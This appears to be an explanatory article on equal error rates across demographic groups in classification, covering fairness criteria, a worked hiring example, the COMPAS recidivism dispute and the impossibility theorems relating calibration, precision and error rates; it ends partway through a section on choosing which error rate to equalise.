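# Equal error rates across demographic groups in classification: the main results and their limits

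## Error rates, groups and the criteria that compare them

A classifier is a rule that sorts people or things into categories using information about them. Courts use classifiers to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals use them to flag patients who may be ill, and police forces use them to judge whether two photographs show the same face. All classifiers make mistakes, and some are wrong more often about one demographic group than about another. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies such differences, have proposed criteria that require a classifier's error rates, or its accuracy, to be equal across groups. Someone chooses these groups before testing starts, usually by one attribute at a time, such as race or sex.

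### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

To check an error rate, we need to know what the classifier decided about each person and the true outcome, which is what later happened or was already the case. In the simplest setting, the decision and the outcome are each either positive or negative. "Positive" is a label for the category that the classifier looks for, and it can be good or bad for the person. A loan applicant predicted to repay has a positive result, and so does a defendant predicted to reoffend. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, call this a frequent source of confusion, because swapping the labels also swaps the meaning of the two kinds of error.

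Most classifiers first give each person a score, often an estimate of the probability of a positive outcome, and then classify everyone above a threshold as positive. The score need not come from machine learning. For example, a doctor who treats everyone with a body mass index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using the index as a score and 30 as the threshold. Lowering a threshold correctly classifies more of the people whose true outcome is positive, but it also misclassifies more of those whose true outcome is negative. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both are equally bad, the best threshold on an accurate probability is one half. If a bad loan loses six times what a good loan earns, the lender should accept only applicants whose chance of repaying is above six in seven.

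Suppose an employer screens job applicants with such a classifier. There are two groups, A and B, with 1,000 applicants each. For a trial period the employer hires all of them, whatever the classifier's verdict, and so learns who can do the job. In group A 500 people can, a base rate of 50%. In group B 200 can, a base rate of 20%. The classifier accepts 80% of the people who can do the job and 20% of those who cannot, in both groups. A confusion matrix counts people by true outcome and by decision:

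| | A: accepted | A: rejected | B: accepted | B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can do the job | 400 true positives | 100 false negatives | 160 true positives | 40 false negatives |
| Cannot do the job | 100 false positives | 400 true negatives | 160 false positives | 640 true negatives |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 320 | 680 |

Every rate in the literature on these criteria comes from dividing some of these counts by others. With TP, FN, FP and TN for the four cells:

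| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (recall, sensitivity) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | FN ÷ (TP + FN) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| True negative rate (specificity) | TN ÷ (FP + TN) | 80% | 80% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 80% | 50% |
| Negative predictive value | TN ÷ (TN + FN) | 80% | 94% |
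| False omission rate | FN ÷ (TN + FN) | 20% | 6% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ everyone | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | 50% | 32% |

The first four rates are conditioned on the true outcome, so they describe an applicant's prospects. Someone who can do the job has an 80% chance of acceptance in either group. Precision, negative predictive value and the false omission rate are conditioned on the decision, so they describe how far the employer can trust it. Of the people the classifier accepts, four in five from group A can do the job, against one in two from group B. The first four rates are equal across the groups, but precision is lower in group B because it has fewer capable applicants to accept and more incapable ones to accept by mistake.

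### The criteria

Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the classifier's decision, each 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and G is the group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) is the probability that the classifier accepts someone, given that the person can do the job and belongs to group A.

**Equalised odds** holds when true positive rates are equal across groups and false positive rates are too:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

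The name "equalised odds" comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They count among its advantages that a perfect classifier always meets it and that a model which does well only on the majority does not. The employer's classifier meets it, but a useless classifier can too. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give the example of an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. Among experienced workers, the bank picks 600 of the 2,000 who would repay and 1,200 of the 4,000 who would not. Among young workers, it picks 60 of the 200 who would repay and 540 of the 1,800 who would not. All four rates are 30%, so equalised odds holds exactly, even though the bank's selection is no better than random.

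**Equal opportunity** keeps the half of equalised odds that concerns people with a positive outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

The criterion allows false positive rates to differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where the positive outcome brings a benefit. In lending, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, but the criterion does not require equal chances for those who would default.

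**Equal accuracy** holds when the classifier is right equally often about each group:

P(Ŷ = Y | G = A) = P(Ŷ = Y | G = B).

Equal accuracy holds in the example, at 80%, partly because the true positive rate and the true negative rate happen to be equal. Accuracy is the average of these two rates, weighted by how many people in the group have each outcome, so the weights make no difference when both rates are 80%. If the true positive rate rose to 90% in both groups, equalised odds would still hold, but accuracy would be 85% in group A and 82% in group B. A classifier can also be equally accurate for both groups and still treat them very unequally. A rule that rejected everybody in group B would classify 800 of its 1,000 members correctly, which is still 80%, but it would turn away every capable applicant in the group.

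**Predictive parity** holds when precision is equal across groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).

The employer's classifier fails this criterion, with 80% for one group and 50% for the other. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on fairness in the design of experiments, notes that the criterion is a growing priority in healthcare. Some researchers also require equal false omission rates, the matching condition for people who receive a negative decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls the two conditions together "sufficiency".

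**Calibration within groups** concerns the score, before anyone applies a threshold. In every group, of the people with score s, a share s must have a positive outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

Suppose the employer's model gives only two scores, 0.8 to everyone it accepts and 0.2 to everyone it rejects. In group A, 400 of the 500 people who score 0.8 can do the job, as can 100 of the 500 who score 0.2, so each score matches the share of people who can do the job. In group B, only 50% of those who score 0.8 and 6% of those who score 0.2 can do it. A manager who read 0.8 as a probability would be right about group A but would greatly overestimate group B. Calibration describes everyone who shares a score as a group, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it does not turn the score into any one person's probability.

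*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven such criteria, three for scores and eight for decisions. An outsider can check all of them from the decisions, the outcomes and the group labels, without seeing inside the model. For the criteria that concern decisions, the eight counts in the confusion matrices above are enough. The example above meets some of these criteria and fails others because the groups' base rates differ, and this conflict is general.

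### Demographic parity and the case against it

**Demographic parity** requires an equal selection rate in each group, whatever the true outcomes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

Demographic parity does not use the true outcome Y, so it is not an error-rate criterion. It can therefore be applied without reliable records of true outcomes. Such records are often missing, and Bargh and colleagues give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity. The criterion also appeals morally, at least where selection brings a benefit, to people who think each group should receive its proportional share.

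Hardt, Price and Srebro had two objections to demographic parity, both of which they credited to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. One is that it does not guarantee fair treatment, because it lets a decision maker choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another. The employer could accept 320 people from group A, all of them able to do the job, and pick 320 from group B at random. Selection rates would be equal at 32%, but about 256 of the 320 from group B could not do the job, and some 136 capable people from group B would be left out. A model with little training data on group B would produce something similar, without any malice. Barocas and colleagues add that the recruits from group B would go on to do badly, and their record would then count against the group.

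The other objection is that demographic parity rules out the perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. Suppose an employer who knew exactly who could do the job would accept 500 people from group A and 200 from group B. To reach parity, the employer would have to reject capable people in A, accept incapable people in B, or both. Hardt and colleagues found it hard to see how a classifier that always matches the actual outcome could count as discriminatory. This objection assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate. If supervisors in the trial period unfairly marked down people from group B, the "perfect" classifier would reproduce their prejudice, and so would one that met equalised odds.

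### Why leaving the attribute out does not help

Keeping race or sex out of a classifier's inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, does not equalise error rates. COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use to predict reoffending, does not ask about race. Yet the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants.

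One reason is that other features carry the same information. Where a person lives is often a good guide to race. Features that reveal almost nothing individually can also reveal a person's group when combined. Barocas and colleagues use the example of a browsing history, in which each site visited is only slightly correlated with being female. If a feature follows a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, with the averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, a model can use it to guess a person's group correctly 54% of the time. With a hundred such features, all independent, the figure rises to 84%, and with four hundred, to 98%. Hardt and colleagues call these traces of group membership redundant encodings. A model trained to predict the outcome will use them whenever they improve its predictions, so deleting the attribute may barely change its decisions.

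Removing every trace of group membership from a test does not guarantee equal error rates. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) studies tests that measure the same ability in the same way in two groups. If one group has a higher average ability and the spread is the same, a common pass mark gives that group a higher true positive rate and the other group a higher true negative rate. The rates differ because the groups are distributed differently around the mark. In the lower-scoring group, a larger share of those who deserve to pass are only just good enough, so a small measurement error can fail them.

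*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports the effects of removing the protected attribute from models in four policy projects. Disparities shrank somewhat in two of them, on funding for school projects and on student outcomes, but did not disappear, and the student models also lost some precision. In a project on housing safety, nothing changed. In one on the mental health of jail inmates, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average. Four projects are too few to establish how often each result occurs, but they show that the method is not reliable. An organisation that never records the attribute also cannot fill in a confusion matrix for each group, so it cannot find out whether its error rates differ.

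### Where the criteria came from

Most of these definitions are about fifty years old. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by race, colour and national origin in employment and federally funded programmes, and discrimination by religion and sex in employment. Colleges and employers relied heavily on tests, and people soon asked whether the tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed, most of it between 1966 and 1976.

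Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, gave the first influential definition of bias in a test. A test is biased against or in favour of a group if its predictions are consistently too low or too high for that group's members. She compared the admissions test scores of Black and white students with their later grades at three colleges. At two, she found no significant difference between the groups in how scores predicted grades. At the third, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by her definition it was slightly biased in their favour.

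Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that this definition applied to the test itself when it should have applied to how people used the test. He proposed that each group's share of acceptances should match its share of people who would succeed. In the running example, the classifier accepts 500 people from group A, where 500 can do the job, and 320 from group B, where 200 can. By Thorndike's standard, it accepts too many people from group B, and the employer should raise the threshold for that group until only 200 are accepted. The same year, Richard Darlington rewrote the rival definitions as correlations between group, test score and outcome, which made it possible to compare them and prove that they usually conflict.

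In *Bias in Selection*, a paper from the early 1970s, Cole objected to Cleary's approach on behalf of applicants. If a test predicts success poorly in one group, that approach requires the group's members to score higher to get in. This protects the institution, but capable applicants lose places because the test is weak. Cole proposed instead that people who would succeed if selected should have the same probability of selection in every group. She called this the equal opportunity model, and Hardt and colleagues published the same formula under almost the same name four decades later. Robert Linn described predictive parity in 1973 without recommending it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal true positive and true negative rates together, which is equalised odds. They rejected it, partly because they thought it could hold only if base rates were equal. Hutchinson and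 Mitchell point out that this is a mistake, and the employer's classifier is a counterexample.

This line of work nearly stopped after 1976. Researchers had several definitions of fairness that led to different conclusions about the same test, and no agreed way to choose among them. In *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, Lewis (1979) tried to choose on statistical grounds for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had to show that its selection of air traffic controllers was fair. She simulated 100 samples of 1,000 people, each with a minority of 100 drawn from the same population as everyone else, and applied Thorndike's ratio, equal true positive rates and equal precision. All three performed about equally well. She found no compelling statistical reason to prefer one and concluded that the choice had to rest on the testing agency's own goals.

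Computer scientists returned to the problem in the 2010s, as machine learning spread into lending, hiring and criminal justice, and the dispute over COMPAS in 2016 brought it to public attention. Hardt and colleagues published their paper that October, with a method for adjusting an existing classifier to meet their criteria. The definitions have changed little since. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still evaluates its models by their gaps in demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity, and describes these measures as standard in fairness evaluations of binary classifiers.

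## Which equalities can hold at the same time

The employer's classifier meets equalised odds and fails predictive parity. In 2016 the same conflict led to a public dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica called the tool biased against Black defendants because its error rates were unequal. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. Both sides' figures were correct, and within a year several researchers had proved that an imperfect tool generally cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable labels when base rates differ.

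### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters tested these scores. They obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, kept the people scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. A new arrest within two years counted as reoffending, but traffic tickets and missed court hearings did not. The reporters treated both medium and high scores as predictions that someone would reoffend. For Black and white defendants with two full years of records, the counts were:

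| | Black: higher risk | Black: low risk | White: higher risk | White: low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

These counts give both sides' figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |

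ProPublica based its case on the first two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk, and among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to be labelled low risk. Northpointe based its reply on the third row. In both groups, about six in ten of the people COMPAS labelled higher risk reoffended.

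Some critics thought a medium score should not count as a prediction of reoffending. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% and 5%, and the ratio between them grew. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the same data and found that the groups' error rates were unequal across the range of cut-offs, although precision was similar at cut-offs of 4 and above.

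*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the data also include too many people who reoffended, and that correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error inflates precision. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those rates covers only people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

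Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates would affect punishment if a higher-risk label led to a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence length between the groups is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added ten months, a gap of 21 percentage points would give these Black defendants sentences about two months longer, on average, than those of their white counterparts.

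### Why precision and error rates conflict

Chouldechova's main result is an equation that links precision, the two error rates and the base rate. It follows from counting. In a group of N people with base rate p, there are pN people with a positive outcome and (1 − p)N with a negative one. The classifier therefore produces TPR × pN true positives and FPR × (1 − p)N false positives, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The number of false positives per true positive is (1 − precision) ÷ precision, so:

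(1 − precision) / precision = (FPR × (1 − p)) / (TPR × p)

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

**FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR**

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are the same for both. Any difference in the odds of a positive outcome, p / (1 − p), then produces a difference in false positive rates.

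In the running example, the odds are 1 in group A, where half the applicants can do the job, and 1/4 in group B, where a fifth can. Suppose the employer wants 80% precision and an 80% true positive rate in both groups. The false positive rate must then be 1 × 1/4 × 80% = 20% in group A and 1/4 × 1/4 × 80% = 5% in group B. The employer could instead make precision and false positive rates equal, but only by accepting a much smaller share of the capable applicants in group A:

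| What the employer equalises | Precision (A, B) | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both error rates | 80%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| Precision and true positive rate | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 80%, 80% | 20%, 80% | 5%, 5% |

The employer can have any two of these equalities but not all three. Doctors face the same problem when they interpret tests. Even if a test is equally good at detecting a rare disease and a common one, a positive result is weaker evidence of the rare disease, because more of the people tested for it are healthy and can be flagged by mistake.

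The identity also reproduces ProPublica's false positive rates from the other figures:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 45%
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 23%

The first factor in each line is the odds of reoffending, the second is the number of false positives per true positive, and the third is the true positive rate. If COMPAS had given white defendants the same precision and true positive rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 27%. The difference in base rates alone would have left a gap of about 17 points. The actual gap was 21 points, so the identity does not show that all of it was unavoidable. Northpointe could also have aimed for equal error rates and given up equal precision. With a true positive rate of 62% and a false positive rate of 34% for both groups, roughly midway between their actual rates,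 precision would have been 66% for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants.

One exception does not require perfect prediction. If a classifier makes no false positives, its precision is 100% in every group, whatever the base rates. For example, if only capable people can earn a certificate, and half of the capable applicants in each group hold it, an employer who hires every certificate holder and no one else has a true positive rate of 50%, a false positive rate of zero and perfect precision in both groups. However, a third of the people rejected from group A could do the job, compared with a ninth of those rejected from group B, so the exception disappears if these false omission rates must be equal too.

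*The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017) extends the conflict to the ratio that Thorndike wanted to equalise in 1971, the number of positive predictions divided by the number of positive outcomes. When base rates differ and a classifier makes both kinds of error, equalised odds, sufficiency (equal precision and equal false omission rates) and equality of Thorndike's ratio are mutually exclusive. Parts of equalised odds and sufficiency can still hold alongside equality of Thorndike's ratio. In the second row of the table above, precision and true positive rates are equal across groups. Thorndike's ratio is also equal, because the employer accepts exactly as many people from each group as can do the job.

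COMPAS also failed this third test. It labelled 58.8% of Black defendants higher risk, more than the 51.4% who reoffended, and 34.8% of white defendants, fewer than the 39.3% who reoffended. Miconi says this gap necessarily follows from roughly equal precision and unequal base rates. But the proof also requires equal false omission rates, and in ProPublica's data these were 35% for Black defendants and 29% for white defendants. Equal precision alone would not have forced COMPAS to be harsher on one group in this sense.

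### Why calibrated scores cannot be balanced

Chouldechova's identity is about decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores behind them. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Scores match outcome rates in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with a positive outcome have the same average score in each group.
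- **Balance for the negative class.** People with a negative outcome have the same average score in each group.

The balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the average score of people with a negative outcome is the false positive rate, and the average score of people with a positive outcome is the true positive rate. By the theorem, all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

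The proof begins with calibration. If ten people in a group have a score of 0.3, three of them have a positive outcome, and their scores add up to three. The same is true at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to its number of positive outcomes. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that its average score equals its base rate, p.

Now let x be the average score of people with a negative outcome, and y the average score of people with a positive one. A share 1 − p of the group has a negative outcome and a share p has a positive one, so the group's average score is also (1 − p)x + py. Therefore:

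(1 − p)x + py = p, or y = 1 − ((1 − p) / p) x

Each group has an equation of this form. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so one pair of values has to solve both equations. In the running example, the equations are y = 1 − x for group A and y = 1 − 4x for group B. These lines have different slopes and cross only at x = 0, y = 1, as do the lines for any two different base rates. Since no score can be below 0 or above 1, these averages require perfect prediction, in which everyone with a negative outcome scores 0 and everyone with a positive outcome scores 1.

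If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, and the proof no longer restricts x and y to a single point. Giving everyone the base rate as a score, for example, then meets all three conditions, although such a score does not distinguish between people.

The running example shows how far apart the averages can be. Group A's scores of 0.8 and 0.2 are already calibrated. To calibrate group B's scores, the employer would replace 0.8 with 0.5 and 0.2 with about 0.06. Capable applicants would then have an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.41 in group B. Incapable applicants would average 0.32 in group A and 0.15 in group B. A capable person from group B would look much less promising on average than an equally capable person from group A, even though each score would match the proportion of capable applicants among those in the group who received it.

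Kleinberg and colleagues allow scores produced by any method, so the theorem covers human judgement as well as software. They assume that the decision maker knows the exact share of positive outcomes among people with each combination of features. Better estimates of those shares would therefore not remove the conflict. They also prove that if the three conditions nearly hold, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal.

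### What the theorems leave open

Calibrated scores can still lead to decisions with equal error rates. The balance conditions concern average scores, whereas an error rate depends only on which side of the threshold each person falls. A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, gives an example with two groups of 50 people. Group 1 has 40 people with a positive outcome and 10 with a negative one, and group 2 has the reverse. The classifier correctly flags everyone with a positive outcome and wrongly flags 2 of the 10 negatives in group 1 and 8 of the 40 in group 2. Both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 20%, so equalised odds holds.

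In the post, each flagged person's calibrated score is the precision for their group, which is 40/42, or about 0.95, in group 1 and 10/18, or about 0.56, in group 2. Everyone else scores 0 because none of them has a positive outcome. A single threshold of 0.5 for both groups reproduces the original decisions. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds, because people with a positive outcome have an average score of 0.95 in one group and 0.56 in the other. Chouldechova's identity also holds, because precision differs between the groups. Similarly, a threshold of 0.3 on the employer's recalibrated scores accepts the same applicants as before, with equal error rates.

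Such cases are rare in practice. As the threshold moves, a group's true and false positive rates trace out its ROC curve. Two groups can have the same pair of rates only where their curves meet, unless the decision maker randomizes some decisions. According to the post, there is no reason to expect this with real data, since a model usually predicts better for one group than for another. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, credit Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar with working out the exact conditions under which suitable scores exist.

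Another possibility is to keep calibration and balance only one of the two classes, which Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues studied in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They assume that nobody can improve the scores for the worse-served group, so the only option is to make the scores for the better-served group less informative. Their method chooses some of that group's members at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group has the same share of positive outcomes as the whole group.

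Suppose the employer has a better model, which accepts 90% of capable applicants and 10% of incapable ones in both groups. After calibration, capable applicants have an average score of 0.82 in group A and 0.63 in group B. The employer wants the averages to match. Giving everyone in group A a score of 0.5, the base rate, would bring the average for capable applicants there down to 0.5. To bring it down only to 0.63, the employer must replace a share α of the scores:

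α = (0.82 − 0.63) / (0.82 − 0.50) ≈ 0.61

The unrounded averages give 0.607, so 61% of group A's applicants would lose their individual scores. Nobody in group B would benefit. The gap between the groups' incapable applicants would also widen, because their average score would rise from 0.18 to 0.37 in group A and stay at 0.09 in group B.

Sometimes even this is impossible. With the employer's original model, capable applicants in group B average 0.41. Withholding every score in group A would lower the average for its capable applicants only to 0.5, so the two averages cannot match. The scores of incapable applicants cannot be balanced either, because they average 0.32 in group A, and withholding every score in group B would raise the average there only to 0.2.

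Pleiss and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no calibrated method achieves the same equality with fewer errors than withholding predictions at random. But they expected most practitioners to object to this, especially in health care or criminal justice, and concluded that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

### When demographic parity fits with equalised odds

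Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a simpler reason. A group's selection rate combines the capable people whom the classifier accepts and the incapable people whom it accepts:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Under equalised odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves:

gap in selection rates = (gap in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

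For the employer, the gap is 30% × (80% − 20%) = 18 percentage points, between selection rates of 50% and 32%. It is zero only if base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, a capable person is no more likely to be accepted than an incapable one. Bargh and colleagues reach the same conclusion graphically, and their invented bank, which picks 30% of every category of applicant, illustrates the second case. They recommend that organisations compare base rates before relying on demographic parity, since enforcing it may rule out equalised odds.

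Demographic parity and equal precision can hold together even when base rates differ. The employer could accept 200 people from each group, of whom 160 in each group are capable. Selection rates would be 20% and precision 80% in both groups, but the true positive rate would be 32% in group A and 80% in group B. If false omission rates must also be equal, the base rates have to be equal too, because a group's selection rate, precision and false omission rate together determine its base rate.

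*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) combines these pairwise conflicts into one theorem about scores. It covers three conditions: the score has the same distribution in each group, it has the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome, and a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in each group. If base rates differ, no score can satisfy any two of these conditions unless it predicts the outcome perfectly or carries no information about it.

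### When small gaps are acceptable

Exact equality is rarely the goal. In 2023, Bell and colleagues tested the effect of a small tolerance. According to the summary of their results in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026), allowing small violations can make it feasible to satisfy several criteria approximately, and better models tend to leave more room to do so.

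Elzayn and Goldin explain why accuracy matters. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, they proved that:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of positives − A's share of negatives)

Elzayn and Goldin relate miscalibration and imbalance to a quantity they call the total unfairness budget, which depends on the mean squared error and the difference in base rates. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences between groups in average outcome at each score. Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences between groups in average score for each outcome. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. If the budget is not zero, miscalibration or imbalance must be nonzero. The budget is zero only if prediction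 is perfect or base rates are equal, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows as a special case.

The identity also applies to accept-or-reject decisions if everyone accepted gets the overall precision as a score and everyone rejected gets the overall false omission rate. For the employer's original classifier, these scores are 0.68 and 0.12, and the mean squared error is 0.150. Group A contains 71% of the capable applicants and 38% of the incapable ones, a difference of 0.33. The budget is therefore about 0.050. Because the error rates are equal, all of it comes from group differences in precision and false omission rate.

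The version with equal precision and equal true positive rates makes fewer mistakes about group B, so its mean squared error is lower, at 0.118, and its budget is 0.039. About 0.023 of the budget comes from the gap in false omission rates and 0.016 from the gap in false positive rates. The employer would need a better test for group B to achieve these rates. Changing the threshold on the old test might not be enough.

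Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS data and three other standard datasets, and tried several existing methods for making models fairer. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and they increased the total because they made predictions less accurate. As the researchers increased a model's penalty for imbalance among people with a positive outcome, that imbalance shrank but miscalibration grew.

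The budget is a net figure, so a gap that favours one group can cancel a gap that favours the other, and a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small. The weights are also small for scores that almost nobody has or that almost only one group has. Someone who cares about the largest gap still has to measure each gap separately.

Smola and Smola derive a limit on equalised odds and demographic parity that is easier to apply. For yes-or-no decisions, it is:

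gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × |TPR − FPR|

The last factor measures how well the classifier separates positive from negative outcomes, and the limit holds whichever group's value is used. The employer's original classifier is exactly at the limit, because 18 points + 0 = 30% × 60%. A classifier that separated outcomes better, or a larger difference in base rates, would force larger gaps.

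For COMPAS, the gaps were much larger than this limit requires. Base rates differed by 12 points, and TPR − FPR was about 27 points for Black defendants and 29 for white defendants, so the gaps in selection rate and false positive rate had to add up to at least 3.5 points. They added up to 45 points, with 24 in selection rate and 21 in false positive rate. The hypothetical rule with a true positive rate of 62% and a false positive rate of 34% for everyone would have had a selection-rate gap of only 3.4 points, but a precision gap of 12 points. With these base rates, equalised odds could nearly have held together with demographic parity, but not with predictive parity.

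Smola and Smola also tested whether real classifiers can reach the limit. They used COMPAS data and two datasets on income, and chose thresholds for each group partly at random. The resulting decisions followed the limit closely up to the most informative rule with equal error rates. Requiring exact equality made the rule less informative only for the group that was easier to predict. For the other group, the rule was as informative as any threshold on the same score.

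The result that gives their paper its name is more general. If two groups' data differ in any way, even with equal base rates, a model that satisfies a finite list of criteria will always violate some criterion not on the list. Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as a possible source of unfairness, including differences that may not matter to anyone. Meeting every criterion on a checklist therefore doesn't prove that a model is fair, but the theorem doesn't make those criteria less useful.

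### Outcomes with more than two values

All the conflicts described so far depend on outcomes being either positive or negative. Elzayn and Goldin show that calibration and balance can be compatible when outcomes take many values, even with imperfect predictions and different group averages.

In one example, the outcome is a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of a loan that someone repays, and all values are equally likely. The model's only input is whether the outcome is above or below one half, so it predicts the average for that half, 0.75 or 0.25. Group 1 makes up 90% of the people above one half and 10% of those below, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the exact outcome. Group 1 therefore repays 70% on average and the other group 30%. Both predictions are still correct on average for each group, so they are calibrated. People with the same outcome also always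 receive the same prediction, so the predictions are balanced.

This example relies on an unusually convenient pattern, in which the model's one input captures every difference between the groups. Elzayn and Goldin also give conditions under which the impossibility returns. One is that membership of a group becomes steadily more common, or steadily less common, as the outcome rises. Another is that people's average predictions never differ by more than their outcomes do. The example fails the second condition because its prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at one half.

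### When people respond to the classifier

The theorems also take base rates as given, but people may change their behaviour if they know how an organisation will classify them and what will follow. A taxpayer who expects an audit may report more income, and a firm that expects an inspection may follow safety rules more carefully. Penn and Patty study organisations that can choose both the classifier and the consequences of their decisions, such as the size of a fine.

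The method has two stages. The organisation first adjusts its decisions, partly at random, so that true and false positive rates are equal across groups. It then changes the rewards or penalties for each group until the same share of each group complies. This share is the base rate, so precision is now equal too, and the two groups' confusion matrices differ only in size. Under mild conditions, this works even if the classifier has better information about one group or if compliance is more burdensome for the other.

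The drawback is that the same decision can have different consequences for different groups. If one group of firms finds it harder to comply, for example, the organisation might have to offer that group a larger reward or threaten it with a larger fine. Penn and Patty point out that institutions already do something similar with means-tested benefits and penalties that rise with income. Setting different penalties by race would be much harder to defend. Penn and Patty also show that equal consequences are sometimes compatible with equal error rates and equal precision.

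This solution works only if people can change the outcome itself. If applicants learn to look better to a classifier without becoming better at the job, the base rate does not change. Patients cannot respond to a hospital's new testing policy by deciding not to have a disease. The result also comes from a mathematical model in which the organisation can predict how each group will respond to incentives. If it cannot, or has no right to treat groups differently, base rates remain unequal and it still has to choose which equality to give up.

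## Choosing which error rate to equalise, and whether to

When base rates differ between groups, an organisation has to decide which kind of equality it wants. If it wants equal error rates, it can narrow the choice by asking whom each kind of error harms, whether a positive decision benefits or burdens the person who receives it, whether one error rate matters or both, and whether to compare the groups' rates by their difference or their ratio. Some philosophers and computer scientists reject the goal of equal error rates because they do not think unequal rates are unfair in themselves.

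### Finding the error that matters

The answers differ for a loan, a cancer screen and a fraud check:

| | Loan | Cancer screen | Fraud check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive decision | The lender expects repayment and lends | The hospital recalls the patient for tests | The insurer investigates the claim |
| False positive | The borrower defaults | A healthy patient has needless tests | An honest claimant faces an investigation |
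| False negative | A reliable applicant gets no loan | A patient's cancer goes untreated | The insurer pays a fraudulent claim |
| Rate to equalise first | True positive rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |

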